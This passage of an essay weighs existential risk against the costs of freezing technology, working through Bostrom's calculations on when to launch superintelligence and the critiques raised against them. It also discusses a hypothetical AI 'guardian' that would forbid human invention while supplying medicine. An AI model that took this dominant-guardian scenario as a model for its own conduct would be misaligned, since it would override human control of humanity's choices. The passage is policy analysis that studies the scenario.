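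A guardian might make the state risk very small. If the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million each year, a frozen world would still be certain to end eventually, but it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting the next thousand years. The conclusion that stagnation is fatal therefore matters mostly to people who give great weight to a future hundreds of thousands of years away.

David Thorstad raised another objection to an earlier draft. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, while in practice technology probably drives the worst dangers. The 2024 model makes risk rise with technology itself, and its authors think this answers him. It does answer that part of his objection, but the model still depends on people being able to make themselves safer by consuming less.

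In the discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter imagined that risk is low now but would reach a very high peak if growth continued. Stopping might then be better than going through the peak. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a freeze is safer when the yearly risk is small and the crossing is dangerous. Another commenter, on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noted that countries afraid of conquest will fund dangerous technology however rich they are. A guardian that prevented wars would remove much of that fear, so people would be more likely to behave as sensibly as the model requires. It would make both growth and a freeze safer.

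### What living people would lose

Someone who takes the person-affecting view can disregard galaxies left unsettled, but still has to count the people who die because nobody invents a cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

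His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by giving them the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. That holds for any risk below 97 per cent, or below 33 per cent if success added only 20 years.

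The averages are equal when the chance of everybody dying at once is 97 per cent, but few people would accept that gamble. Bostrom's later calculations allow for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries.

They also allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), *p* the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The wait that gives the longest average life is

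*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait 9.4 years. If safety work achieves nothing, they should launch at once even at a risk of 95 per cent, but never at 99 per cent.

These answers depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, and safety work achieves nothing, they should never launch superintelligence at a risk of 50 per cent. A permanent ban can therefore be the best choice even when only living people count. In most of Bostrom's cases, though, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years just before using it widely. He adds that his analysis alone does not support any particular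 policy.

Häggström thinks Bostrom cannot disown the conclusion so easily, since he chose to publish this calculation and leave future generations for later. He also argues that most people don't care almost exclusively about the length and quality of their own lives, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. Requiring consent is fair, but the requirement applies to a freeze as well. A freeze would also impose a deadly risk on people, such as a cancer patient whose cure never arrives because the world has voted to stop research.

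Readers commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. One said that people want their children to be happy and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that most technology is already a black box to most people and that AI could explain things better. Another reader said the same argument could have led earlier generations, who also faced certain death, to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that we would probably not be here if they had. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics.

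His basic comparison also leaves out a middle course, in which people ban superintelligence but keep improving medicine. A general freeze would stop that medical progress too. The deaths to count against a freeze are therefore those that research would otherwise have prevented, not all 62 million deaths a year. There might be few of these preventable deaths in the first year and very many by the fiftieth.

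The old and the sick would bear most of this loss, because they cannot wait for the freeze to end. Bostrom suggests that this could help make a temporary pause permanent. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of delay, and by the time those decades have passed, other healthy people will have replaced them. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would usually end the delay, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power, such as a guardian.

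### If the guardian supplies the medicine

Goertzel's nanny would work to abolish disease, so it could hand out new drugs while forbidding people to invent any. This would not be a complete freeze, because people would still adopt new technology, but it would avoid much of the harm a complete freeze would do to people. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 5.7 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year instead of 62 million.

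Bostrom's calculations show how much this would weaken the case for hurrying towards a more powerful AI. The table gives the best pause length in one of his scenarios, where the AI is ready and safety work moves very fast for a few months and then slows down.

| Risk if launched at once | People die at today's rate | Medicine has already cut deaths | The same, for people who care more about later years |
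|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Good medicine makes a long delay much easier to justify, but none of these delays is permanent. Bostrom assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good as before, so people would still gain from it even if they no longer died of old age. Someone who doubted that improvement would be willing to wait longer.

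If the guardian is itself a full superintelligence, people have already taken the largest risk in these calculations by building it. Withholding its medicine would give up a benefit without avoiding that risk. Neyman's night watchman has no duty to provide health care, so under that design a freeze on human research would cause many more deaths unless somebody added that duty.

Long lives would also be hard to combine with frozen technology. If births stayed at about 130 million a year and people lived for 1,400 years on average, the population would eventually level off at about 182 billion. The farms of 2026 could not feed that many, so people would need to have about 96 per cent fewer children or also accept new farming methods from the guardian. A freeze that exempted medicine might then have to exempt agriculture, energy and housing too.

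Other losses would remain no matter how generous the guardian was. Patients could not decide which diseases it studied first, or pursue a treatment it thought unimportant. A deaf community might want better sign-language tools while the guardian worked on curing deafness. People who would have liked to find the cures themselves would lose that purpose. On the view Bostrom held in 2013, humanity would also still be giving up nearly everything it could have become.

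The guardian would also have to decide how much to explain. If it taught doctors to make each new drug, they could keep making the drugs if the guardian failed, but some would learn techniques that also help to make a weapon. Delivering only finished pills would keep that knowledge from people who might misuse it, but patients would have no treatment if deliveries stopped.
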